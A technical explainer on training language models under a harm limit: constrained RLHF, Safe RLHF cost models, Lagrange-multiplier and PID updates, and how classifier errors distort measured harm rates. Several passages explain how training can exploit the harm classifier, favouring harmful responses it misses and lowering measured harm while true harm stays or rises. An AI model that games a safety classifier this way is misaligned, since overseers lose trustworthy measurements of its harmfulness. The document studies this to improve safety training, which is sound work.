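# Training language models under a harm limit, and how they learn to exploit the harm classifier

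## What it means to train a language model under a harm limit

A harm limit is a ceiling on a language model's harmful output during training. Developers train the model to give answers that people find as useful as possible while keeping its average harm score, or the share of its answers that a classifier flags, below a number they chose beforehand. The method combines reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of turning a text predictor into an assistant, with constrained optimisation, which engineers have used for decades on systems that must do well on one measure without failing on another.

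### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, the action is a complete response y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y when given x.

Developers start with a model they have already fine-tuned on written demonstrations to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to assign a score r(x, y) to any response y to a prompt x. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), sets out the standard assumption that a person prefers response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))), which depends only on the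 gap between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score would change no prediction, so comparisons alone can rank responses but can't determine the absolute level of their scores.

In each training step, the policy generates a response to a prompt from a dataset, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation shifts the policy's probabilities towards responses that scored well. An episode is usually just one prompt and one completion, and the completion doesn't affect which prompt comes next (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), whereas in classical reinforcement learning an agent takes many steps, each of which changes the situation it faces next.

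The reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and without restraint the policy can drift into text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model π₀, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The objective becomes

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over prompts and responses. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started; a small β leaves more room to raise the reward. The best policy for this objective has a closed form, which Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, take as their starting point:

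π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

### A second score and a fixed weight

A harmful response can score high on helpfulness, sometimes higher than a harmless one. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full, well-organised answer ranks above a refusal on helpfulness but below it on harmlessness. They therefore asked annotators to rank the two qualities separately and trained a cost model c(x, y) alongside the reward model. Because rankings don't set a zero point, the annotators also labelled each response harmful or harmless, and the cost model learned to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. Other projects use a ready-made guard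 model, or a general language model that answers a yes-or-no question about the response. The term harm classifier covers all of these.

The people responsible for a model usually want to limit how often it gives harmful answers, to at most 2% of the time, say. The obvious way to use both scores is to train on r − ν·c, with a fixed weight ν, and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged. But ν only sets how much reward offsets one unit of c, so choosing a ν that meets the limit requires knowing how the policy will respond to it.

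A toy case makes the conversion explicit. Suppose a prompt allows just two responses, one harmful (cost 1) and one safe (cost 0). The starting model picks the harmful one 20% of the time, and the reward model prefers it by a gap of Δ. Put the penalised reward into the closed form above, and the odds of the harmful response after training are

p/(1 − p) = (0.2/0.8) · exp((Δ − ν)/β).

With Δ = 1 and β = 0.5, a weight of 2.25 brings the harm rate p to 2%. The same weight would leave p at 13% if the gap Δ were 2, or at about 7% if Δ stayed at 1 and β were 1. A real run averages over thousands of prompts, each with its own gap and starting odds, which nobody knows in advance.

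Developers find the weight on the harm penalty by trial and error, training the model, measuring the results, then adjusting the weight and training again. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, a study that trained a small vision-language model to decline harmful requests, describes the usual outcome as "a point on a safety-helpfulness curve that nobody chose". Dai and colleagues tried seven weights, from 0.01 to 100, to trace that curve for one model. A weight that works for one task may not work for another. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that code generation tolerated a fairly wide range of weights, while on mathematical reasoning safety fell sharply outside a narrow range. That paper studies a weighted loss in fine-tuning rather than a penalised reward, but in both cases developers don't know the right weight in advance.

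A fixed weight can, in principle, work as well as a limit. In the toy case, training with a weight of 2.25 (to two decimals) gives the same policy as a 2% limit. With a limit, though, developers don't have to find the weight themselves. They set the limit they want, and the training run adjusts the weight to meet it.

### The constrained problem

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) covers problems of this kind in general. A single controller has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and it optimises one while keeping the others within bounds. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward at each step. The constrained version adds one or more costs and allows only policies that keep the expected total of each cost within its own limit.

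Language-model training needs very little of this machinery. The state is the prompt, the action is the response, and the episode ends there, so transitions and discounting drop out. What remains is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

with d as the harm limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the problem in this form. Readers who compare papers should watch the sign, since Dai and colleagues write the condition as E[c] + d ≤ 0, and a larger d is then stricter. The reduction also has a cost of its own: it cannot represent harm that builds up over a conversation. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the longer version for that reason or a similar one, with dialogue histories as states and costs that accumulate over turns.

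A policy is feasible if its expected cost is at most d. The margin is how far the cost falls below the limit, so a measured rate of 3% under a 5% limit leaves a margin of two percentage points. The constraint binds when the policy that training would choose without it exceeds the limit. In the earlier toy case, with Δ = 1 and β = 0.5, training on helpfulness alone would raise the probability of the harmful response from 20% to 65%. A 2% limit therefore binds, and the best feasible policy gives the harmful response exactly 2% of the time, with no margin. If people instead preferred the safe response by a gap of 2, training on helpfulness alone would reduce the probability of the harmful response to below 0.5%, and the limit would have no effect.

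When the constraint binds, a model trained under a 5% harm limit ends up at about 5%, even if it could be made safer.

### Three things the limit can mean

The formula above limits an average, but an operator who asks for a safe model may have something else in mind. McMahan, in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, names almost-sure, expectation and chance constraints among those that researchers study. For a language model they come to this:

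- Almost-sure: the model never writes a harmful response. The cost is at most zero for every prompt and every response that has any probability at all.
- Expectation: the cost is low on average, E[c] ≤ d.
- Chance: harmful responses are rare. The probability that c exceeds a threshold is at most some small α.

Training usually enforces the expectation constraint. Dai and colleagues first wrote down the almost-sure version, then replaced it with a limit on average harm, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible response stays within the limit. Du and colleagues make the same substitution and list several later methods that also do so.

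Average harm can be low even when failures are frequent. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves this by placing a fraction α of cases just above the threshold for unacceptable harm and all other cases at zero. The average is then barely more than α times the threshold. With a threshold of 1, for example, 9% of cases can exceed it while the average stays within a limit of 0.1. The proof assumes that harm scores cannot be negative. Cost models of the Safe RLHF type can give negative scores, which makes the problem worse because very safe answers offset harmful ones. If nine responses in ten score −2 and the tenth scores +10, the average is −0.8, so the policy satisfies a limit of zero even though 10% of its responses are harmful.

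If the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, an expectation constraint is also a chance constraint, because the average cost equals the rate of harmful responses. Han approximates this by using the classifier's probability of harm as the cost, which works to the extent that those probabilities match the actual frequencies of harm.

A language model that samples its text cannot satisfy the almost-sure constraint. In the closed-form solution, training multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential, which is never zero. A heavier penalty makes a harmful response less likely, but no finite penalty reduces its probability to zero. It would also be infeasible to check that the probability was zero. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that calculating the exact probability of harm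 on even one prompt would require a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, there are 10^500 of them.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small, safety-trained open-weight models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. With one response per request, generated by always taking the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic judge labelled the responses, and over 10,000 samples even a very rare false alarm will show up, so these figures are probably somewhat high. But if the judge errs about equally often on every model,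 false alarms could contribute at most roughly Olmo's 17.9%, and Llama's figure is far above that. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query produces an average of one harmful output a day if a model receives a million queries a day.

### Enforcing the limit

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight on the cost that is adjusted during training. After each batch, the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit. It raises the weight if the cost is too high and lowers it, never below zero, if the cost is within the limit. In the toy case, the algorithm would be searching for 2.25 while the policy trains. It corrects the weight only after a violation, and tends to do so late. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), which studies simulated navigation and locomotion, describes the typical pattern: the policy behaves unsafely while the multiplier is still small, becomes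 too cautious once it has grown large, and oscillates between the two. How much this matters depends on whether every policy during training must meet the limit, as *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* requires, or only the final one. For a language model that trains offline, a temporary violation mostly means some harmful text in a log, which many developers could accept.

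A barrier penalty acts earlier. It is small while the policy is far from the limit and grows steeply as the margin shrinks, so further gains in reward stop outweighing the penalty before the policy reaches the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab use a related idea from control engineering. Their update lets the constrained quantity rise only at a pace proportional to the remaining margin, and they contrast this with a "reactive dual variable", meaning a multiplier. Acting early leaves part of the allowance unused. A strict barrier also needs a policy that starts inside the limit, and an initial model may not. In Safe RLHF, for example, human raters found 53% of the initial model's answers harmful.

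Whichever device developers choose, it relies on the harm classifier's scores, and this is the central risk of the approach. Han calculates that if a multiplier settles somewhere between zero and its cap, the rate of harm according to trusted labels is d − b, where d is the limit and b is the classifier's bias (its average score minus that rate). A classifier that understates harm by three points therefore turns a 10% limit into 13%. Overstatement also causes problems. Han set a 10% limit on refusals of benign requests, using a scorer that overstated refusals by 16 points, and the multiplier on that limit kept climbing although an independent judge found refusals in only 2% of cases. About two hundred labelled responses per question were enough to correct most of that bias. Bias that training itself creates is harder to deal with. Training favours responses with low harm scores, including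 harmful responses that the classifier wrongly scores as harmless. The measured harm rate, the share of outputs that the classifier flags, can then be below the limit while the true harm rate, the share that careful human reviewers would call harmful, stays the same or rises.

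## Deciding what to limit and how to measure it

Training needs a harm score for every response the policy writes, so developers first have to build a model that produces these scores from human judgements of harm. For the Safe RLHF cost model, Dai and colleagues defined 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and their annotators labelled a response harmless only if it posed no risk in any of them. They trained the model on both these labels and the annotators' rankings of responses by harmlessness.

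### The cost-model loss

Take a pair in which the annotators found response A more harmful than response B. The loss for that pair, which training tries to make small, is

−log σ(c(A) − c(B)) − log σ(s_A · c(A)) − log σ(s_B · c(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term shrinks as A's score rises above B's. The other two shrink as harmful responses move above zero and harmless ones move below it.

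Suppose A is harmful and scores 2, while B is harmless and scores −1. The ranking term is 0.05, and the label terms are 0.13 for A and 0.31 for B. If we add 5 to both scores, the ranking term stays at 0.05 because the gap hasn't changed, but B's label term rises to 4.02 because a harmless response now scores 4. This penalty keeps the zero point in place. Dai and colleagues describe each label as an extra comparison with an imaginary response that scores zero, exactly on the boundary.

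On held-out data, a cost model trained on all three rounds of the project matched 85.83% of the labels and 70.44% of the rankings. The rankings were noisy because annotators agreed with one another on safety only 66.53% of the time.

### The objection to ranking

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the ranking term can outweigh the labels. With k responses to a prompt there are k(k−1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so five responses give ten comparisons and five labels. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt. In Pandit and colleagues' toy example, one harmless response scores −0.9 and a second harmless response is slightly worse. Comparisons push the second response's score up, while its label pushes the score down. At a two-to-one ratio of ranking terms to label terms, the best-fitting score for the second response is about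 +0.1, which classifies a harmless answer as harmful.

The count doesn't match the loss as Dai and colleagues wrote it. They average the ranking and label terms over the same pairs, so a response's label enters once for every comparison the response takes part in. In the toy example the ratio is then one to one, and the second response's best score is −0.45, which is below zero. The same holds for any number of responses. If the highest-scoring harmless response had a positive score, then in each comparison its label would pull the score down with a force above one half, while the ranking term would pull it up with a force of at most one half, so a positive score can't minimize the loss. This assumes that annotators never rank a harmless response as worse than a harmful one, and that each score can move freely. A real network shares its parameters across all responses and will get some of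 them wrong, but the loss doesn't require those errors.

Pandit and colleagues also have empirical evidence, which is harder to dismiss. They scored individual answers with the Safe RLHF cost model and found positive scores on harmless ones:

| Response | Human label | Safe RLHF cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a novelist that a character can't pick a lock without a lockpick | harmless | 0.80 |
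| Explains how deepfakes work and how to detect them | harmless | 0.72 |
| Refuses to explain social engineering, calling it dangerous and unethical | harmless | 0.70 |
| Explains how forensic laboratories detect poison | harmless | 0.60 |
| Suggests ways for citizens in a dystopian plot to smuggle information past surveillance | harmful | 0.84 |

The paper attributes the scores to keywords such as "lock picking" and "dangerous". That's plausible, but a clean test would change the keywords and keep the meaning fixed. The harmful answer scores highest and all five scores are close together, so a misplaced zero or a rescaled output would explain the table about as well.

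On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, they report that the same cost model flagged all 534 harmful responses but also 422 of the 466 harmless ones. Its accuracy was therefore 58%, compared with the 86% that Dai and colleagues measured. A different version of the model or a different cut-off could explain the gap. A developer who plans to reuse a published cost model should check whether a score of zero separates harmful from harmless responses before setting a limit.

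Their replacement uses binary labels instead of rankings. They fine-tuned the top six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, an open-weight model, to output a probability of harm. Annotators marked anything that could assist misuse as harmful, whatever the user's apparent intent. Trained on the Safe RLHF data, this classifier correctly labeled 444 of the 466 harmless responses and 526 of the 534 harmful ones. They also trained policies against a version fitted to their own examples. When they kept the Lagrange multiplier, human evaluators judged 71.0% of answers to 200 jailbreak prompts safe, up from 57.0% with the original cost model. When they also replaced the multiplier with a hinge penalty, the figure rose to 91.5%.

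Dai and colleagues had already tried something similar and got the opposite result. When they used the raw output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training reduced harm much less than with the combined cost model. Their explanation is that rankings distinguish a bad answer from a worse one, which gives training a direction, while labels show whether the policy is over the limit.

The two experiments don't settle the matter. Pandit and colleagues changed the base model and the training data along with the loss, so dropping the rankings may explain little of their gain. Dai and colleagues ran a closer comparison, but they tested only one model and used GPT-4 as the judge. The present evidence makes a reasonable case for using rankings to guide training, but a much weaker one for using the resulting score to define the limit.

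### An average score is not a rate

Dai and colleagues capped the average cost at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the next two. Even under the cap of −3, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If 90 of 100 responses score −4 and 10 score +6, the average is exactly −3, so the policy meets the limit with 10% of its responses harmful.

The scale of the scores also isn't fixed. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each round and penalised large scores in the later rounds but not in the first, so a score of −3 from one model may not mean the same as −3 from another.

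Developers can avoid most of this by averaging probabilities of harm, as Han did, instead of raw scores. Treating σ(c) as that probability turns a score of −4 into 1.8% and a score of +6 into 99.8%. The average over the 100 responses is then 11.6%, close to the true 10%. Averaging the scores first and then applying σ gives σ(−3), or 4.7%, which is less than half the true rate. Counting the responses that score above zero is simpler and gives exactly 10%.

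Reinforcement learning can use such a count as its cost, since the algorithm only needs a number for each response. But a response that improves from +6 to +1 still counts the same, so training doesn't reward the improvement. Training can instead use the graded score to update the policy and the flagged rate to check whether the policy is over the limit.

### What classifier errors do to the limit

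A flagged rate still contains the classifier's mistakes. Two quantities describe them. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. Together they give

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to correct scores from language models that grade other models' answers. The same relation applies to harm classifiers without change.

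If the harm classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, the measured rate is 3% plus 0.87 times the true rate. A policy that never writes anything harmful still has a measured rate of 3%. Under a 5% limit, the true rate can be at most 2.3%. Meeting a 2% limit would require a true rate of −1.1%, which is impossible.

A policy can meet that 2% limit only by changing its harmless answers so that the classifier raises fewer false alarms, and it can do this while still giving some harmful answers. If 1% of its responses stay harmful, they add 0.9 percentage points to the measured rate, and the policy can meet the limit by cutting false alarms from 3% of harmless answers to about 1.1%. In practice, this means avoiding harmless text that looks harmful, and the multiplier will keep rising until the policy does so.

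*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open-weight safety classifier, lists the subjects most prone to false alarms, including defensive cybersecurity, chemical-safety education, support for people who self-harm, and clinical discussion of eating disorders. Harmless requests on these subjects share their vocabulary with harmful ones, so removing sensitive words from the harmless training examples wouldn't help. Other false alarms come from misreading figurative language. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its classifier flagged prompts over phrases like "charge", "punish" and "burn it down". It also reports that the benchmark's own label was debatable for many apparent false alarms, so measured specificity can be too low as well as too high.

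The figures of 90% and 97% are, if anything, generous. The classifier in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.00% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are designed to look alarming, and 9.05% of those in WildJailbreak, which also includes disguised attacks. It would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than on either test set.

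Benchmark scores can hide the problem, because a much larger share of responses is harmful in benchmarks than in a trained policy's output. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on responses of which 45% were harmful. The best reached an F1 score of 86%, where F1 combines the share of harmful responses caught with the share of flags that are correct. The hypothetical classifier above would reach an F1 score of 93% on the same mix, with 96% of its flags correct. If only 2% of a policy's responses were harmful, just 38% of the classifier's flags would be correct, so training would mostly penalise harmless responses.

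If sensitivity and specificity are known, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Estimating the classifier's error rates requires human labels, and a low limit requires many. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a less accurate judge, about 200 labels narrow the uncertainty interval to less than ten percentage points, which is still too wide to enforce a 2% limit. By their variance formula, estimating a true rate near 2% to within one percentage point would take roughly 1,500 labelled harmless responses, even with unlimited classifier scores. Human reviewers could get the same precision by labelling about 750 randomly chosen outputs. Correcting for classifier errors therefore saves labour only if developers can reuse the correction from one version of the policy to the next.

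A correction estimated on one model's outputs often can't be reused for another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that judges validated on one model's outputs do worse on another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined a judge marking answers to biology questions. The denominator of the correction, which is 0.87 in the running example, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Fiedler also found a case in which reusing one correction for two models led to an apparently confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

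Those questions tested knowledge rather than harm, but Pandit and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their classifier caught 98.5% of harmful responses in the Safe RLHF test data. The version fitted to their own examples passed 786 of 1,000 new responses from a Safe RLHF policy, and human experts judged 72 of those 786 harmful. Even if all 214 flagged responses were harmful, the classifier would have caught only about 75% of the harmful responses.

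### Disagreement over what counts as harmful

The arithmetic treats the true rate as a fact, but it depends on a definition of harm, and classifiers embody different ones. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, which two Llama models gave under an automated jailbreak attack. One of the researchers labelled 48 of the responses harmful, a rate of 4.6%. The counts they report for four of the evaluators give these rates:

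| Evaluator | Harmful responses caught (of 48) | Harmless responses flagged (of 992) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's rate is closer to the human figure than Llama Guard 3's, but only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. Fewer than a quarter of its flags were correct. Many of the incorrect flags were on refusals that mentioned bombs, because it scored the response without the request. Such errors would be tolerable when reporting an overall rate but harmful in training, where the penalty applies to individual responses and would teach the policy to avoid that wording when it refuses.

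Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to requests for misinformation. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, some evaluators flagged it for violence and others accepted it as parody. The cut-off also matters. The same scores on a five-point scale gave a harm rate of 4.6% when 3 and above counted as harmful, and 1.3% when only 5 did.

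In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) tries to make this choice explicit. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, labels content safe, unsafe or controversial. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy of whoever runs the system. Such content counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

To create the label, the team split its training data in half. On each half, it trained a strict and a loose classifier by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples, then used both to classify the other half. It labeled an example controversial if the two classifiers disagreed. The label therefore marks cases where a classifier's output depends on the balance of its training data. These probably overlap with the cases people argue about, but the procedure didn't measure disagreement between people.

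The choice of mode greatly affects scores on some benchmarks. On prompts from Aegis, which has a strict labelling policy, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 score of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, it scored 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. The headline average of 90.0% for English prompts uses the better mode for each benchmark, while using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86%. Someone training a language model has to pick one mode without knowing which will match the eventual reviewers' judgments.

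The modes differ less on responses, which are what a harm limit normally covers. The largest gap for responses was on Safe RLHF's own data, at 70.5% against 64.2%. Even so, a policy whose output is 1% unsafe and 4% controversial would have a harm rate of 1% in loose mode and 5% in strict mode, so it would meet a 2% limit only in loose mode.

### Choices to fix before training

Developers first need to decide whether the limit applies to an average score or to a rate, and whether a rate counts single responses or whole conversations. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, they also need to decide whether the reasoning counts. Wu and colleagues found cases where the reasoning described how to carry out a harmful request even though the final answer refused it. Including the reasoning makes harm harder to measure. The largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 84% on final responses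 but 76% on reasoning.

A harm rate also depends on the mix of prompts used to measure it. Suppose a policy answers 20% of harmful requests harmfully and never errs on ordinary ones. Its harm rate is 2% if a tenth of the prompts are harmful requests and 10% if half are. False alarms vary with the mix too, since questions about poisons or weapons trigger more false alarms than questions about cooking. Dai and colleagues changed the mix between rounds and added new prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous model. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it made the same numerical limit stricter in some rounds than in others.

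Developers should set the limit after choosing the mix of prompts. They can collect answers to those prompts, keep the answers that people judge harmless, and run the classifier on them. The share it flags is a floor under the measured rate, so a limit below it would penalise harmless text however safe the policy becomes. In the running example, holding the true rate to 2% requires a measured limit of about 4.7%. A developer who finds that too high needs a better classifier rather than a lower limit.

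Everything that affects the classifier's verdicts has to stay fixed: the model version, its instructions, the cut-off and the treatment of controversial content. Wan and colleagues recommend first writing down the intended definition of harm, then choosing an evaluator that fits it and checking that evaluator against a small labelled sample. For a limit of a few per cent, the sample can't be very small. The sample should consist of answers from the policy about to be trained, since error rates measured on another model's answers may not carry over.

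## Enforcing the limit with a Lagrange multiplier

With Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues brought the Lagrange multiplier, the self-adjusting weight on the harm score, to language models. Most later work either modifies their algorithm or tries to avoid its drawbacks.

### From a limit to a moving weight

The constrained problem can be folded into one expression, with λ ≥ 0 as the multiplier:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ · (E[c] − d).

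Fix a policy and look for the λ that makes L smallest. If the average cost exceeds the limit d, a larger λ always lowers L further, so there is no smallest value. If the policy meets the limit, the last term can't lower L, so λ = 0 gives the smallest value and L equals the original objective. Maximising that smallest value over policies therefore rules out every policy over the limit and picks the best of the rest:

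max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ).

Training works in the opposite order, minimising over λ the best value g(λ) that any policy can reach for that λ. The two orders give the same answer if at least one policy is strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), because L is concave in the policy's probabilities and linear in λ. The slope of g is d − E[c], with the cost measured under the best policy for that λ. Gradient descent on g therefore raises λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under.

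In the toy case from the first section, with a 2% limit, the harm rate at λ = 0 is 65% and the slope is −0.63. At λ = 2.25 the rate is 2% and the slope is zero. At λ = 3 the rate is 0.5%, but the slope is only +0.015. A policy can exceed a 2% limit by up to 98 percentage points but fall below it by at most 2. If λ moves in proportion to the excess, a low limit therefore makes it rise quickly and fall slowly. With the 2% limit, one batch with a 12% harm rate raises λ as much as five batches with no flagged responses lower it.

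### One training step of Safe RLHF

A step in the algorithm of Dai and colleagues goes as follows.

1. The policy writes two responses to each prompt in the batch.
2. The reward model and the cost model each score the finished responses. The algorithm also computes the KL charge for every token, subtracts half of it from the reward and adds the other half to the cost.
3. Critic networks, which predict the scores to expect from the text so far, turn the results into two advantages. A_r is how much more helpful a response was than expected, and A_c is how much more harmful.
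4. The algorithm combines the two as (A_r − λ·A_c)/(1 + λ) and shifts the policy towards responses for which the result is positive. Proximal policy optimisation limits the size of the shift. A separate loss on ordinary instruction data keeps the model from losing its general skills.
5. The algorithm updates the multiplier by ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·J_C, where α is a step size and J_C is the average cost minus the limit. J_C comes from a moving average over recent batches.

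Suppose a response scores 1.5 higher than expected on helpfulness and 1 higher than expected on harm. Its combined advantage is +0.67 with λ = 0.5 and +0.25 with λ = 1, so training makes it more likely in both cases. With λ = 4 the advantage is −0.5, so training makes it less likely.

The update works on ln λ so that λ stays positive, and the extra factor of λ is there because the slope of λ·J_C with respect to ln λ is λ·J_C. With α = 0.04, the value used in the second and third rounds, and a start at λ = 1, a constant gap between cost and limit gives:

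| Updates | Cost 2 above the limit | Cost 2 below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 3.96 | 0.55 |

From the same starting point, λ rises faster than it falls because 1/λ changes by roughly α·J_C per update, here 0.08. When λ is rising, 1/λ shrinks toward zero and would reach it after about twelve updates, so λ grows very fast. The exact formula gives 8.4 after twelve updates and more than 60 after fourteen. If the cost then dropped to 2 below the limit, the next update would take λ from above 60 to below 0.5. This update formula therefore needs a ceiling on λ.

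Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from producing huge policy updates, but it also holds the policy closer to its starting point, relative to the reward, than the formula for L suggests. This is because the two halves of the KL penalty add up to β/2 after the division, whatever λ is, while the reward shrinks as λ grows. In the toy case with β = 0.5, the multiplier would have to settle near 4.4 instead of 2.25, and no multiplier could bring the harm rate below about 0.5%. With the paper's β of 0.1 and costs of several points, this floor is too low to matter. It could matter with a strong KL penalty and a classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1.

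### What the Safe RLHF experiment found

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions but has had no safety training, and ran the procedure three times, with new data and a new cost model each time. They called the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Human raters judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

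Helpfulness rose as well. In Elo scores based on the raters' comparisons of pairs of models, Beaver-v3 gained 364 points over Alpaca on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, raters would prefer Beaver-v3 about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged the same models, the gains were 245 points on helpfulness and 268 on harmlessness.

They also compared the moving multiplier with the seven fixed weights, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did.

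This last result is a little odd, because in theory training with the right fixed weight gives the same policy as enforcing the limit. The tested weights were far apart, so the right one may not have been among them. The fixed-weight objective, as the paper writes it, also lacks the division by 1 + λ, so the runs differed in step size and in the effective strength of the KL penalty. The comparison shows that adjusting the multiplier during training beat a coarse search over fixed weights, but it is weak evidence that the adjustment itself helps.

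The fall from 53% to 2% is too large for rater error to explain. But a model that answers half of these prompts harmfully is easy to improve, and current models start from a much lower rate. The team used its own prompts, and the test set included a tenth of its red-teaming prompts, which were written to attack earlier versions of the same models. The raters followed the project's definition of harm, and every conversation was a single turn. Elo scores compare models with each other, so they don't measure how many harmless requests Beaver-v3 refused. And because the data, cost model and limit all changed between rounds, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the multiplier.

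### Lag, overshoot and oscillation

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that the ordinary multiplier update is integral control, a rule that adds up past errors and acts on the total. Like a badly tuned integral controller, it can overshoot and oscillate.

The multiplier rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost falls back to the limit and no more pressure is needed. The policy keeps getting safer and less helpful, and the multiplier falls only gradually while the cost is below the limit. By the time the multiplier is low again, the cost is rising back through the limit. The multiplier trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle. A moving average of the cost, such as the one in Safe RLHF, adds further delay.

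The remedy is a standard one in engineering, PID control, which adds two terms to the accumulated total:

λ = max(0, K_P · (excess now) + K_I · (accumulated excess) + K_D · (latest rise in cost)).

The three K's are constants that the developer chooses. The proportional term, K_P, responds to the current excess and disappears as soon as the excess does. Suppose the cost over four batches is 2 above the limit, then 1 above, then at the limit, then 1 below. With K_I = 0.1, and with or without K_P = 0.5, the multiplier is:

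| Excess over the limit | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integral term only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| With the proportional term | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

With the integral term alone, the pressure is still at its peak when the policy meets the limit. Using both terms makes the pressure greatest at the start, when the violation is worst, and removes it by the time the policy is somewhat below the limit. The derivative term, K_D, reacts only to increases in cost and can raise the multiplier while the policy is still within the limit. Barrier penalties take this idea much further.

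Stooke and colleagues tested this on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals without touching hazards. The plain multiplier overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. In the environment they studied most closely, which used a four-legged robot, the proportional term reduced most oscillations to the level of noise over a wide range of K_I. Raising K_I alone also removed them, but it lowered the reward because the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot had little time to learn its task. In another task with the four-legged robot, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

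They also addressed a problem that language-model developers share, which is that the right multiplier depends on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards become ten times larger, so does the right multiplier, and someone has to retune every constant. Reward and cost models have arbitrary scales, so this happens whenever a developer retrains one of them. The fix was to rescale the cost's gradient to the same length as the reward's. On a simple navigation task, the learning curves then barely changed with rewards multiplied by 0.1 or 10.

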